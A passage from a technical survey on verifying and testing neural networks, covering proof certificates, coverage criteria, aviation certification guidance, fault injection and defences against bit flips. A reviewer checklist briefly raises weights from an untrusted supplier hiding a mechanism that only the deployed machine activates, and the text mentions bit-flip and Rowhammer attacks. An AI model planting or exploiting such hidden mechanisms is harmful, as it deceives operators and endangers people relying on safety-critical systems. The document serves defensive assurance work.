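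Under the 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the region. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed software versions on an ordinary processor, and ignore any output the tool supplied. If the computed output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output violates the property only when an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool that found the counterexample still receives full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof.

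This stops the tolerance from turning a true property into a false one. But the reference run also rounds, so the verdict on a counterexample very close to the limit may depend on the software version. Fixing the version makes the verdict repeatable, but the deployed system may still behave differently.

### Proof certificates

A proof certificate lets a small, separate checker confirm a proof without repeating the search. For a ReLU network, the certificate can consist of the verifier's case tree and a list of multipliers for each leaf. The checker multiplies the known linear inequalities by these multipliers and adds the results. If the total contradicts the assumed violation, the leaf contains no counterexample. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no solution.

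The earlier tree for y ≤ 2.5 has this certificate:

| Case | What is known about y | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 off | y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1), ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | y = x₁ + x₂ | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1), 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| Both on | y = 2x₁ | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every combination, that no multiplier is negative and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The first row also uses neuron 2's range of −2 to 2, so the certificate has to justify that range in the same way.

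The size of the certificate grows with the tree. Katz and colleagues' proofs of the first ACAS Xu property needed about 37,000 splits per network on average. With roughly 900 multipliers per leaf, three for each of the 300 neurons, a certificate for such a tree would hold about 33 million numbers, or about 270 megabytes at 8 bytes each. Justifying the neuron ranges would add more. Verifiers based on bound propagation could store less, because the slopes α and the values β serve as multipliers. A checker could recompute each leaf's bound once from these values, with careful rounding, instead of repeating the tuning.

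Verifiers do not yet routinely produce certificates. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing methods of producing proofs are tied to particular verifiers, so they can't be used to check the answers of most other tools. Ladner and colleagues cite three papers on certificates from 2022 to 2026, and describe mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition. Even a checked certificate usually proves a statement about exact arithmetic, so the engineer still has to account for rounding in the deployed network.

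### What a reviewer should ask for

- A checksum showing that the verified file and the deployed file are identical, including any quantization and any step that prepares the inputs.
- The precision, hardware, library versions and batch size of the deployed system, and evidence that repeated runs give identical outputs.
- The smallest margin the verifier proved, next to a bound on the rounding error for that system. "Proved" alone doesn't show whether the margin is 0.5 or 10⁻⁹.
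- The verifier's version and settings, including whether it rounds outward and on which processor.
- The verifier's results on problems with known answers that use the same types of layer as the network under review.
- A checked certificate or, failing that, a second proof from a tool that doesn't share the first one's code for computing bounds.
- A rerun of every reported counterexample, and of the inputs with the smallest margins, on the deployed system itself.
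- The origin of the weights. If they come from an untrusted supplier, a proof about exact arithmetic does not rule out a mechanism that only the deployed machine activates.

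## Coverage measures for test suites

When a proof is infeasible, engineers have to rely on tests and need a way to judge whether they have enough. Software engineers use coverage criteria, which specify the parts of a program that tests must exercise. Since 2017, researchers have proposed more than a dozen such criteria for neural networks. Many take little computation, but there is little evidence that test suites with high coverage detect more faults.

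### MC/DC in aviation software

DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, asks for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) where a failure could be catastrophic. A decision is an expression that determines which way the program branches, and its conditions are the true-or-false parts it consists of. Under MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use this decision as an example:

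((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Together, the first two tests give every condition and the decision both values. But all three conditions change at once, so these tests don't show the effect of any single condition. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third. So four tests are enough to show the effect of each condition, while covering all combinations would take eight.

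A network's code has so few branches that MC/DC is easy to satisfy. The example network's only decision is the check inside ReLU, which both neurons can share. At the input (0, 0.5), neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, so this one test achieves 100% MC/DC. One test could do the same for a network with a million neurons. If the programmer writes ReLU as a maximum instead, the code may contain no branches.

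### Neuron coverage

The testing tool DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage in 2017 as a substitute for code coverage:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

The threshold t is often 0. In the faulty variant of the example network, both neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂), so the single test (1, 0) switches both on and gives 100% coverage. The output is 2, which is within the limit of 2.5, so the test passes. A second test, (−1, 0), switches both neurons off and also passes, with an output of 0. Together the two tests cover both states of every neuron, but they miss the violation at (1, 1), where the output is 4.

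Real networks can be almost as easy to cover. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon (2019) used two tests to reach 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network, but found many other inputs that exposed faulty behaviour.

### Sections and boundaries

DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, also considers how strongly each neuron responds. The tester first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output. Multisection coverage divides this range into k equal sections. For N neurons:

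multisection coverage = (sections reached by at least one test) / (k·N)

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2N)

If the training data fill the whole square, both neurons of the faulty variant range from 0 to 2. With k = 2, the tests (0, 0) and (1, 0.1) reach every section and pass. With k = 4, the top section starts at 1.5, and any test that reaches it gives an output of at least 3, so full coverage would expose the fault.

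Finer sections don't help as much when a failure depends on a combination of neurons. Suppose the original network had to satisfy y ≤ 1.9. The five tests (0.6, 0), (0.6, ±0.5) and (0.8, ±0.75) reach all four sections of both neurons, and y never exceeds 1.6. At (1, 0), both neurons output 1 and y is 2, which breaks the requirement. The tests had brought each neuron to that level separately, but never both at once.

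If x₁ + x₂ never exceeded 1 in the training data, the test (1, 0.2) would count toward boundary coverage by pushing both neurons of the faulty variant above their ranges, but the output of 2.4 would still pass. Boundary coverage of this network also can't exceed 50%, because a ReLU neuron whose recorded minimum is 0 can't go below that lower boundary.

### MC/DC for neurons

Sun and colleagues adapt MC/DC by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. In their notation, a neuron's sign is positive if its total is at least 0 and negative otherwise. Two tests x and x′ give sign-sign coverage of neuron i in one layer and neuron j in the next if:

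sign(i, x) ≠ sign(i, x′)

sign(h, x) = sign(h, x′) for every other neuron h in the same layer as i

sign(j, x) ≠ sign(j, x′)

Three related criteria replace one or both sign changes with a large enough change in value.

This is weaker than MC/DC in software, because the other neurons must keep their signs but not their values. In an example by Sun and colleagues, the first neuron of a layer goes from 0.4 to 0 between two tests, the second goes from 0 to 2, and the third stays at 0. A neuron in the next layer multiplies the first two by 2 and −7, so its total falls from 0.8 to −14. The tests count as covering the effect of the first neuron, but the second neuron caused the sign change. Switching off the first alone would have lowered the total only to 0, which still counts as positive.

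In the faulty variant, both neurons always switch together, so no two tests can differ in the sign of only one. Sign-sign coverage of their effect on a later neuron would stay at 0% however many tests the engineer added. The engineer might investigate and find the fault, but many fault-free networks also have neuron pairs that no test can cover.

Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured how much of several networks the standard test images cover. Tiny TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the runway centre line, and ResNet20 classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. For the MC/DC variants, they grouped neurons into larger sets to keep the computation manageable. The results are in percent:

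| Criterion | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 | Tiny TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | 100 | 100 | 67.65 |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 23.81 | 13.99 | 52.94 |
| Multisection, k = 10 | 95.0 | 98.75 | 62.35 |
| Multisection, k = 1,000 | 60.23 | 71.16 | 43.54 |
| Boundary | 0.87 | 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Sign-sign | 5.77 | 24.66 | 27.60 |
| Value-value | 100 | 99.63 | 46.88 |

The same images cover 100% or 14% of ResNet20's neurons, depending on the threshold. The network misclassified 31.3% of those images, so full coverage doesn't mean a network works well.

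Usman and colleagues suggest that Tiny TaxiNet's coverage is low because its simulated test images vary too little. Coverage may instead be low because no valid input can switch on some of the network's neurons. A verifier could check this by trying to prove that a neuron's total is never above 0 in the input region. If it succeeds, no test in that region can cover the neuron.

### Surprise adequacy

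Surprise adequacy, introduced in 2019, measures how different a test is from the training data, as the network represents them. It compares traces, which are lists of neuron outputs. One version, for classifiers, is a ratio of distances:

surprise(x) = ‖trace(x) − trace(a)‖ / ‖trace(a) − trace(b)‖

Here a is the training input whose trace is nearest to x's, among those in the class the network assigns to x, and b is the nearest input to a from any other class. If x is 2 units from a, and a is 4 units from b, the surprise is 0.5. Other versions estimate how probable x's trace is, or measure its distance from the class average.

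Surprise has no natural upper limit, so the tester picks one and divides the range below it into buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test. The distance ratio is slow to compute because the tester has to compare every test with all the training data. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, needed more than 12 hours to assess one test suite for ImageNet, while the faster criteria took minutes.

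### NLC, a layer-wise criterion

Yuan and colleagues argue that neurons in a layer work together, so a criterion shouldn't count them one by one or reduce their outputs to on and off. Their criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the outputs of each layer vary and how strongly they vary together. For a layer of m neurons:

NLC of the layer = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The covariance cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the average product of the two neurons' deviations from their means over the test suite. When i = j, it is the neuron's variance. The network's NLC is the sum of its layers' NLC values.

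In the faulty variant, the tests (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give each neuron the outputs 1 and 0. Every covariance is then 0.25, and so is the hidden layer's NLC. Adding (1, 1) raises the NLC to 0.67, so a search for higher NLC would favour the test that exposes the fault. Adding (0.5, 0) instead lowers it to 0.17, because that test's outputs lie midway between the existing ones.

Adding a test can't undo what earlier tests exercised, so it should never lower coverage. Yuan and colleagues therefore update NLC only when a test would raise it, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. For example, the tests (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0.5, 0) give 0.25 in that order and 0.17 in reverse.

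Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, measured this effect by presenting the same test images in 20 random orders. The lowest value was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest for CIFAR-10 networks, and 7.46% to 10.42% below for ImageNet networks. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so NLC reflects little of what happens in the other layers. Since NLC has no maximum, testers can't use it to tell what share of the testing is done or when to stop.

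They suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the outputs spread over, but accept that the value would still depend on order. The determinant would also fail on the faulty variant, where it is 0 for every test suite because the two neurons always have equal outputs.

### Using coverage to generate tests

Coverage can also guide the search for new tests. In coverage-guided fuzzing, a program picks an existing input and changes it at random, for instance by rotating or blurring an image. If the new input raises coverage, the program adds it to the pool of inputs and may change it again later. Yuan and colleagues also required each new image to stay close to the one it came from, so that either fewer than 20% of the pixels changed or every change to a pixel was less than 40% of the brightness range.

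Other tools search for inputs that meet a specific target. DeepXplore follows the gradient towards inputs that switch on new neurons and also make several networks for the same task give different outputs. A difference suggests an error even if nobody has labelled the input, but Sekhon points out that all the networks may be wrong in the same way. Sun and colleagues use linear programming to find the smallest change to an input that produces a required pattern of neuron signs. In the original example network, neuron 2 is off at (0, 0.5). The smallest L∞ change that brings its total up to 0 moves the input to (0.25, 0.25).

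### Whether coverage predicts faults

Sekhon's two tests for LeNet-1 were an early sign that neuron coverage was too easy to satisfy. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues questioned whether raising neuron coverage was useful. According to Kim and colleagues, the 2020 study found that raising it could produce less natural images and could correlate negatively with finding faults.

Yuan and colleagues obtained a similar result when they measured how much different test suites increased coverage over the training data alone. For a ResNet50 classifier on CIFAR-10, ordinary test images added 2.15 percentage points of neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75. Images altered by a PGD attack added only 1.43 points, although more than 98% of the attacks succeeded. But the PGD images added 13.83 points of boundary coverage, while the ordinary images added none.

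To test whether boundary coverage was responding to errors, the researchers altered 1,000 test images with another attack but kept only changes that left the network's answer the same. These changes still raised boundary coverage by 3.33 points. The increase reflected unusual neuron outputs, which can occur with or without an error.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether coverage reflects diversity. They made 100,000 variants of 100 test images by adding random noise. For the same network, these variants added 40.5 points of multisection coverage with k = 10, while the 10,000 real test images added 8.9. NLC was higher for the real images (1.03) than for the noisy variants (0.47). They concluded that the older criteria respond more to the number of tests than to their diversity.

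Kim and colleagues object that the expected rankings in these experiments are only assumptions. Noisy copies may look alike to a person but produce quite different neuron outputs, and a suite of only unusual inputs may find many faults while covering little of the network's normal behaviour.

They tested one of the assumptions with 101 mutants, which are networks containing deliberate faults that imitate developers' mistakes. A test suite "kills" a mutant if it can distinguish the mutant from the original network. The ordinary CIFAR-10 test images killed 44 mutants, and images with harmless adversarial changes killed 46, although Yuan and colleagues had treated the altered images as the weaker suite. The assumed ranking therefore can't serve as a fixed standard for judging criteria, though a difference of two mutants doesn't show that the altered images are generally better.

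### Results for language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven criteria on transformer-based language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and used small edits, such as misspellings, to make two altered sets of the same size. The edits in one set left the model's answer unchanged, and those in the other caused an error.

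Both sets raised coverage by almost the same amount. For BERT and similar models, boundary coverage rose by 19.3 points with the harmless texts and 19.8 points with those that caused errors. Ren and colleagues reported an average difference of 0.32% across all criteria and model types. Several differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to help an engineer judge whether a test suite exposes errors.

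The criteria did better at measuring diversity. In 26 of 33 settings for classification, they ranked varied texts above altered copies of a small sample, and in 30 of 33 they ranked suites with two classes above suites with one. NLC and its order-dependent version were the least reliable at distinguishing varied texts from altered copies, giving the expected ranking in 3 of 6 settings. This is nearly the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues found for images, so a criterion that works for one kind of network may not work for another.

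### The case for coverage

The best argument for these criteria is that they can guide the search for tests. In the fuzzing experiments by Yuan and colleagues, NLC led to a higher rate of errors than random changes or any other criterion they tried. Kim and colleagues reject NLC as a measure of whether testing is sufficient, but they consider these experiments well designed and accept that NLC is useful for guiding the search.

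Ren and colleagues found a smaller benefit for language models. Starting from 1,000 texts, they generated 10,000 altered ones with each method and counted those that caused an error:

| Guidance | Errors found | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | not reported |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Upper boundary only | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
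| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

For the same number of texts, combining the three criteria found 29% more errors than random changes did. But computing coverage takes time, and without a running time for the random method, it isn't clear which would find more errors in an hour.

Coverage can also help engineers choose among existing tests and find missing ones, even if high coverage is not evidence of safety. If an engineer can label only 1,000 of 100,000 recorded images, selecting those that activate different neurons may give a more varied set than choosing at random. A list of neurons that few tests activate can show where to look for missing cases.

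### Covering the input domain

A tester can also ask which real situations the tests include, without looking inside the network. For a taxiing aircraft, an engineer might list four kinds of weather, three light levels, four runway surfaces and four ranges of distance from the centre line, which give 192 combinations. Pairwise coverage requires only that each pair of values from different lists, such as fog and a wet runway, occur together in at least one test. There are 84 such pairs, and 16 well-chosen tests can cover them all.

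The method assumes that most failures involve only a few interacting factors, as experience has shown for conventional software. It also requires someone to list the right factors. Input distribution coverage, a method from 2023, removes the need for this list. It trains a generative network to describe each image with a few numbers, then checks which combinations of those numbers the tests include. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. However, the generative network can't represent conditions that were missing from its training data.

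Full coverage of situations still leaves most inputs untested. If each input of the example network is divided into four ranges, pairwise coverage requires a test in each of the 16 cells of the square. For the faulty variant, the test in the upper right cell could be (0.55, 0.6), where the output is 2.3, and the whole suite could pass despite the fault.

A verifier can measure coverage for untested inputs too, as the share of the region where it has proved the property. When the square is divided into four equal boxes, interval bounds prove y ≤ 2.5 for three of them, or 75% of the square. Dividing the fourth box into four proves one more piece and raises the share to 81.25%. Further splitting brings the share closer to 92.97%, but no higher, because the network violates the property in the rest of the square. The engineer then knows where the network is safe and can restrict its use or retrain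 it.

The share of a region's volume is a meaningful measure for networks with a few physical inputs, but not for networks that take images. An image has so many pixels that a box half as wide as the region in each dimension fills almost none of it. Certified accuracy is more informative for images.

### What aviation guidance asks for

The coverage rules of DO-178C still apply to the conventional code that runs a network. The 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes a different approach, called learning assurance, for the behaviour the network has learned. The applicant first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system will work, and shows that the data cover and properly represent this domain.

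The applicant then measures performance on separate test data, justifies the performance expected on new data, and shows that the network remains stable when its inputs change slightly. The final steps confirm that these properties still hold when the network runs on the aircraft's hardware. Formal proof can supply some of this evidence. In a joint 2023 study, EASA and Collins Aerospace examined how, using a network that estimates how long a component will last.

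The concept paper is guidance, not a binding rule. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, a step towards formal requirements. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have also been working on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aviation systems that use machine learning. The standard was still a draft when EASA published its concept paper. Before relying on it, an applicant needs to confirm that a final edition is in force and that the certifying authority accepts it.

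## Injecting faults into weights, activations and hardware

The possible single-bit flips in a network's stored weights form a finite list, with 192 entries for the example network and about 4.4 billion for VGG16. But each flip creates a different network, and checking whether that network satisfies its property again means accounting for infinitely many inputs.

### The 192 faults of the example network

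The effect of a flip depends on which bit it changes. The table shows six flips in the weight of −1 that connects x₂ to the second neuron, and the network's largest output on the square after each one.

| Flipped bit | New weight | Largest output | y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest digit bit | −1.00000012 | 2.00000012 | Holds |
| Highest digit bit | −1.5 | 2.5 | Holds, no margin |
| Lowest exponent bit | −0.5 | 2.5 | Holds, no margin |
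| Second-lowest exponent bit | −0.25 | 2.75 | Fails |
| Sign bit | 1 | 4 | Fails |
| Highest exponent bit | −∞ | ∞ | Fails |

The last row follows from the number format. The exponent bits of 1.0 are 01111111, so flipping the first bit makes them all 1, which represents infinity.

In exact arithmetic, 22 of the 192 flips break the property. Eight others raise the maximum to exactly 2.5, where a rounding error could push the output over the limit. Running all 192 faulty networks on the input (1, 0.5) would reveal only seven of the 22. Running them on both corners, (1, 1) and (1, −1), would reveal all 22, but knowing that these two inputs are enough requires analyzing the network.

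A fault can also cause harm without violating the property. If the weight from x₁ to the first neuron changes sign, y becomes |x₁ − x₂|, which never exceeds 2. But at (0.5, 0.5) the output falls from 1 to 0, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.2 does not sound when it should.

### Planning an experiment

The engineer first chooses a fault model, usually a single flipped bit in one weight or one activation (the value a neuron passes on). A fault can also be permanent. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) describes weights stuck at zero or one as a common failure in memristive hardware, which stores weights as electrical resistances. In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) give every weight or activation the same small chance of an error, so several faults can occur at once.

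The next choice is where to inject faults, and *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) compares the options. Software injection is fast and works before the hardware exists, but it leaves out much of what happens inside a chip. Simulating the chip's circuits is more faithful but slower, and it requires the chip's design. Irradiating a real chip is the most realistic option, but it requires a special facility.

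The engineer then picks test inputs and decides how to classify the outcomes. A fault may have no effect, cause a crash or hang, or change the result without raising an alarm (silent data corruption). Bires and colleagues count a failure whenever the network's top answer differs from the one it gives without the fault. Other researchers measure how much accuracy the network loses on a test set.

### How many injections are enough

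Leveugle and colleagues published the standard formula for the sample size in 2009:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1)/(t²·p(1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults, e the margin of error and p the expected share of failures. Setting p to 0.5 gives the largest sample. At 99% confidence, t is 2.576. For VGG16 and a margin of one percentage point, the sample size n is about 16,600, and a network with ten times as many weights would need almost the same number. For the example network n is 190, so the engineer might as well inject all 192 faults.

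This sample estimates one average failure rate over all faults, which can hide the dangerous ones. Suppose a flip in the highest exponent bit always caused a failure and no other flip ever did. The average would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. The sample can also miss small layers. VGG16's first layer has 1,792 of the 138 million parameters, so a sample of 16,600 faults would include none from that layer about four times in five. If only 0.1% of the 4.4 billion possible flips cause failures, there are still 4.4 million harmful faults, but a margin of error of one percentage point is ten times the rate being measured.

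Researchers therefore sample each combination of layer and bit position separately, which can take over a million injections. TreeFI needs far fewer because it also takes into account the value before the flip. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 1 into infinity, 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸ and 0 into 2, but it turns 3 into almost 0.

For each layer and bit position, TreeFI divides the stored values into groups that a flip changes by similar amounts. It gives each group k a risk score rₖ between 0 and 1, based on the size of that change, and distributes the injections in proportion to:

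Wₖ·√(rₖ(1 − rₖ))

Wₖ is the share of values in the group. A group whose score is close to 0 or 1 gets few injections because its outcome should be predictable. The final estimate weights each group's measured failure rate by Wₖ. Bires and colleagues compared TreeFI with an earlier method that doesn't group values, aiming for a one-point margin at 99% confidence with both:

| Network and faults | Earlier method | TreeFI |
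|---|---|---|
| ResNet8, activations | 740,354 injections, 7 h 13 min | 34,934 injections, 28 min |
| RepVGG-A0, activations | 1,812,919 injections, 26 h 46 min | 103,552 injections, 1 h 41 min |
| ResNet8, weights | 753,050 injections, 14 h 34 min | 79,426 injections, 1 h 30 min |
| DeiT-Tiny, weights in six layers | 310,446 injections, 100 h 55 min | 48,465 injections, 15 h 46 min |

For activation faults in ResNet8, a small image classifier, Bires and colleagues also ran all 9.4 million possible injections on their test inputs, and TreeFI's estimates were on average within one point of the true rates. The larger networks have no exhaustive results to compare against. This matters because the risk score reflects how much a fault changes a number, which may differ from how much it changes the network's answer. If a harmful group of faults gets a score near 0, TreeFI will hardly test it.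 Of 88 settings tried on ResNet8, 28 missed the one-point target, mostly those that pushed the scores hardest towards 0 or 1.

### Which bits, layers and number formats matter

In floating-point networks, flipping the high exponent bits does the most damage. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a single flip changes a weight from 0.078 to about 2.7 × 10³⁷. They cite attacks on floating-point networks with success rates of nearly 99%.

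Storing weights as integers limits the damage a bit flip can do. If the example network stores its weights as 8-bit integers, with 127 standing for 1, the worst flip changes a weight by 128 steps, or about 1.01. Of the 48 possible flips, four break the property, and the largest output any of them allows is 3.01. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that networks with 4-bit weights tended to resist flips better than those with 8-bit weights. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) examines networks that replace arithmetic with small lookup tables, where a flip changes one table entry instead of the size of a number.

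The evidence on which layers are most vulnerable is less consistent. Earlier research cited in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* found the lower layers of image networks more fragile than the higher ones, and in ResNet8 the first three layers had the highest failure rates. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also found that vulnerable parameters were more common in the early layers of ACAS Xu networks, but in small digit-recognition networks they were mainly in the middle layers. Engineers therefore have to measure each network to decide which layers to protect.

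### Silent data corruption in language models

A fault during training can change the weights that all later training builds on, whereas a fault during ordinary use may spoil one answer. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults into GPU matrix-multiplication instructions during language model training. Some faults produced invalid numbers that spread through the computation. Others caused brief spikes in the loss or left the weights permanently different from those of a fault-free run. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao also propose a check that uses little compute to flag suspicious weight updates.

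An easily seen spike may not be the worst outcome of a fault. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and cause lasting damage. A test that measures only the step after the fault could therefore rank a temporary error as worse than a lasting one.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduces LLMFI, a tool that injects faults at a chosen place and time while a language model generates its answer. Timing matters because the model generates text one token at a time, so an early error can affect everything after it.

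Injection measures how often a fault causes harm once it has occurred. Only field data can show how often faults occur, and companies publish little of it. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors, and attributes six to silent data corruption. The true number may be higher, since six counts only the corruptions that someone noticed.

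### Faults in a physical chip

Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, tested a small commercial accelerator that plugs into a USB port. A magnetic coil one millimetre wide, held just above the chip, delivered a single 160-nanosecond pulse either before or while the chip classified 512 photographs. Each row of the table covers 256 trials. A small change means accuracy moved by 1 to 50 percentage points, and a collapse means it fell by more than 50 points and stayed down.

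| Network | Time of pulse | No change | Small change | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | While classifying | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | While classifying | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | While classifying | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | While idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | While idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | While idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

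In 18% to 31% of trials, accuracy collapsed to below 5% until the researchers reloaded the network. Meanwhile, the chip kept returning answers without an error message. Pulses also caused collapses when the chip was idle, so checking the weights only when they are loaded isn't enough.

These percentages don't predict failure rates in the field, because the researchers chose a spot and a voltage that often disturbed the results, and an electromagnetic pulse is only a substitute for radiation or electrical noise. The experiment is better evidence about the kinds of failure to expect. It also covers faults that weight flips in software can't reproduce, such as a corrupted instruction.

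### Protecting the network

Error-correcting memory is the most general protection against flipped weights. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to correct one flip and detect two. Error-correcting memory doesn't cover errors in the arithmetic units. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also point out that no existing defence guarantees protection against deliberate attacks. In a Rowhammer attack, for instance, a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

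A range check compares each value with the limits seen in normal operation. In the example network, both hidden neurons stay between 0 and 2, so a check on them would detect an infinite value immediately. It would never detect the flipped sign at the second neuron, because that neuron's output still stays between 0 and 2. A check on the final output would detect this fault only when y exceeds 2, which happens on 12.5% of the square.

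A range check would also miss some of the collapses in the physical experiment. In those, the accelerator's output scores stayed within their usual range of about −10 to 30 while most answers were wrong. In other collapses, the scores jumped to ±1023.5, the limit of the accelerator's number format, which a range check would catch.

Kučerák and colleagues suggest regularly classifying reference images with known answers. In the second kind of collapse, the damaged network still agreed with the healthy one on about 23% of images. A check with one reference image would therefore miss the fault about 23% of the time, and a check with five would miss it less than 0.1% of the time if their results were independent.

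Storing three copies of every weight and taking a majority vote corrects any fault that affects only one copy, but triples the memory. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, triplicated only the most important 1% of weights. They ranked the weights with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network to estimate how much each weight contributed to it. On AlexNet, an image classifier, accuracy fell by at most 2% under injected bit flips. When they chose the 1% by weight size instead, accuracy dropped below 30%, and it was lower still when they chose at random.

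They also compared how much extra memory each method needed to limit the loss of accuracy to 5% when one weight in 10,000 was faulty. Triplicating every weight needed 200%, triplicating weights selected by size needed 21%, and triplicating weights selected by relevance needed 1%. The last figure looks too low, since two extra copies of 1% of the weights take up 2%.

The test was also mild, because Soroush and colleagues always flipped bit 29, the second-highest exponent bit. This reduces any weight between about 10⁻¹⁹ and 2 in size to almost 0, whereas flipping the highest exponent bit can make it enormous. They also placed the flips among the critical weights, so the test provides little evidence about faults in the unprotected 99%.

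Debnath and colleagues protect a network from faults by dividing its layers between two types of accelerator, without copying anything. They choose the division based on each layer's sensitivity to faults, as well as speed and energy use. Across five image classifiers, this raised accuracy under faults by an average of 9.8 percentage points, but took 2.4% more time and used 3.3% more energy.

### Bounding the effect of failed neurons

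Even a complete list of injections covers only the inputs that the engineer ran. A proof can cover all inputs and all faults of a given kind together. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) bounds the change in the output when fₗ neurons in each layer l send wrong values:

change ≤ C · Σₗ fₗ · K^(L−l) · Π_{m>l} (Nₘ − fₘ)·wₘ

C is the largest value a faulty neuron can send, K the Lipschitz constant of the activation function and L the number of hidden layers. Nₘ is the number of neurons in layer m, and wₘ is the largest weight leading into it. The product runs over all later layers, including the output.

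If one hidden neuron of the example network can send any value from 0 to 2, the formula bounds the change in y at 2, so y could reach 4. It does reach 4 at (1, 1) if the second neuron is stuck at 2. In a deep network with 100 neurons per layer and weights of up to 0.1, each additional hidden layer after the fault multiplies the bound by about 10.

*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) bounds the error when each neuron or weight fails at random with a small probability. The bound assumes that neighbouring neurons in a layer behave similarly.

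### Proofs over ranges of weights

Analogue chips make every weight slightly inaccurate, so the proof has to allow all weights to vary at once. If each weight in the example network can be off by up to δ, the largest output is:

(1 + δ)(2 + 4δ) = 2 + 6δ + 4δ²

The limit of 2.5 therefore holds for errors of up to about 0.079 in every weight. A general verifier needs to find such a bound without a formula derived by hand. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes a version of CROWN that accepts a range for each weight. When a range includes both positive and negative values, the weight's sign no longer determines whether to use a neuron's upper or lower line, so the method needs extra rules.

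*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) instead bounds how much the gap between two class scores can shrink when a layer's weights change. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes these bounds as pessimistic. The bounds depend on the product of the norms of all later layers, so they are loose for the same reason as the norm bounds on input changes.

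Verification is harder when the weights vary as well as the inputs, because unknowns then multiply each other, as in the δ² term in the example. If only the inputs vary, the network multiplies them by constants, and a ReLU network is linear for each choice of which neurons are active. But two neurons in a row with unknown weights v and w and no activation function turn an input of 1 into v·w, so a question about the output can become a system of polynomial equations.

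Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that finding a harmful combination of weights within given ranges is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem defines the complexity class ∃ℝ, which contains NP. Most researchers believe it is larger than NP. The result holds even when the ranges are very narrow, and even for networks without activation functions, which ordinary verification handles in polynomial time.

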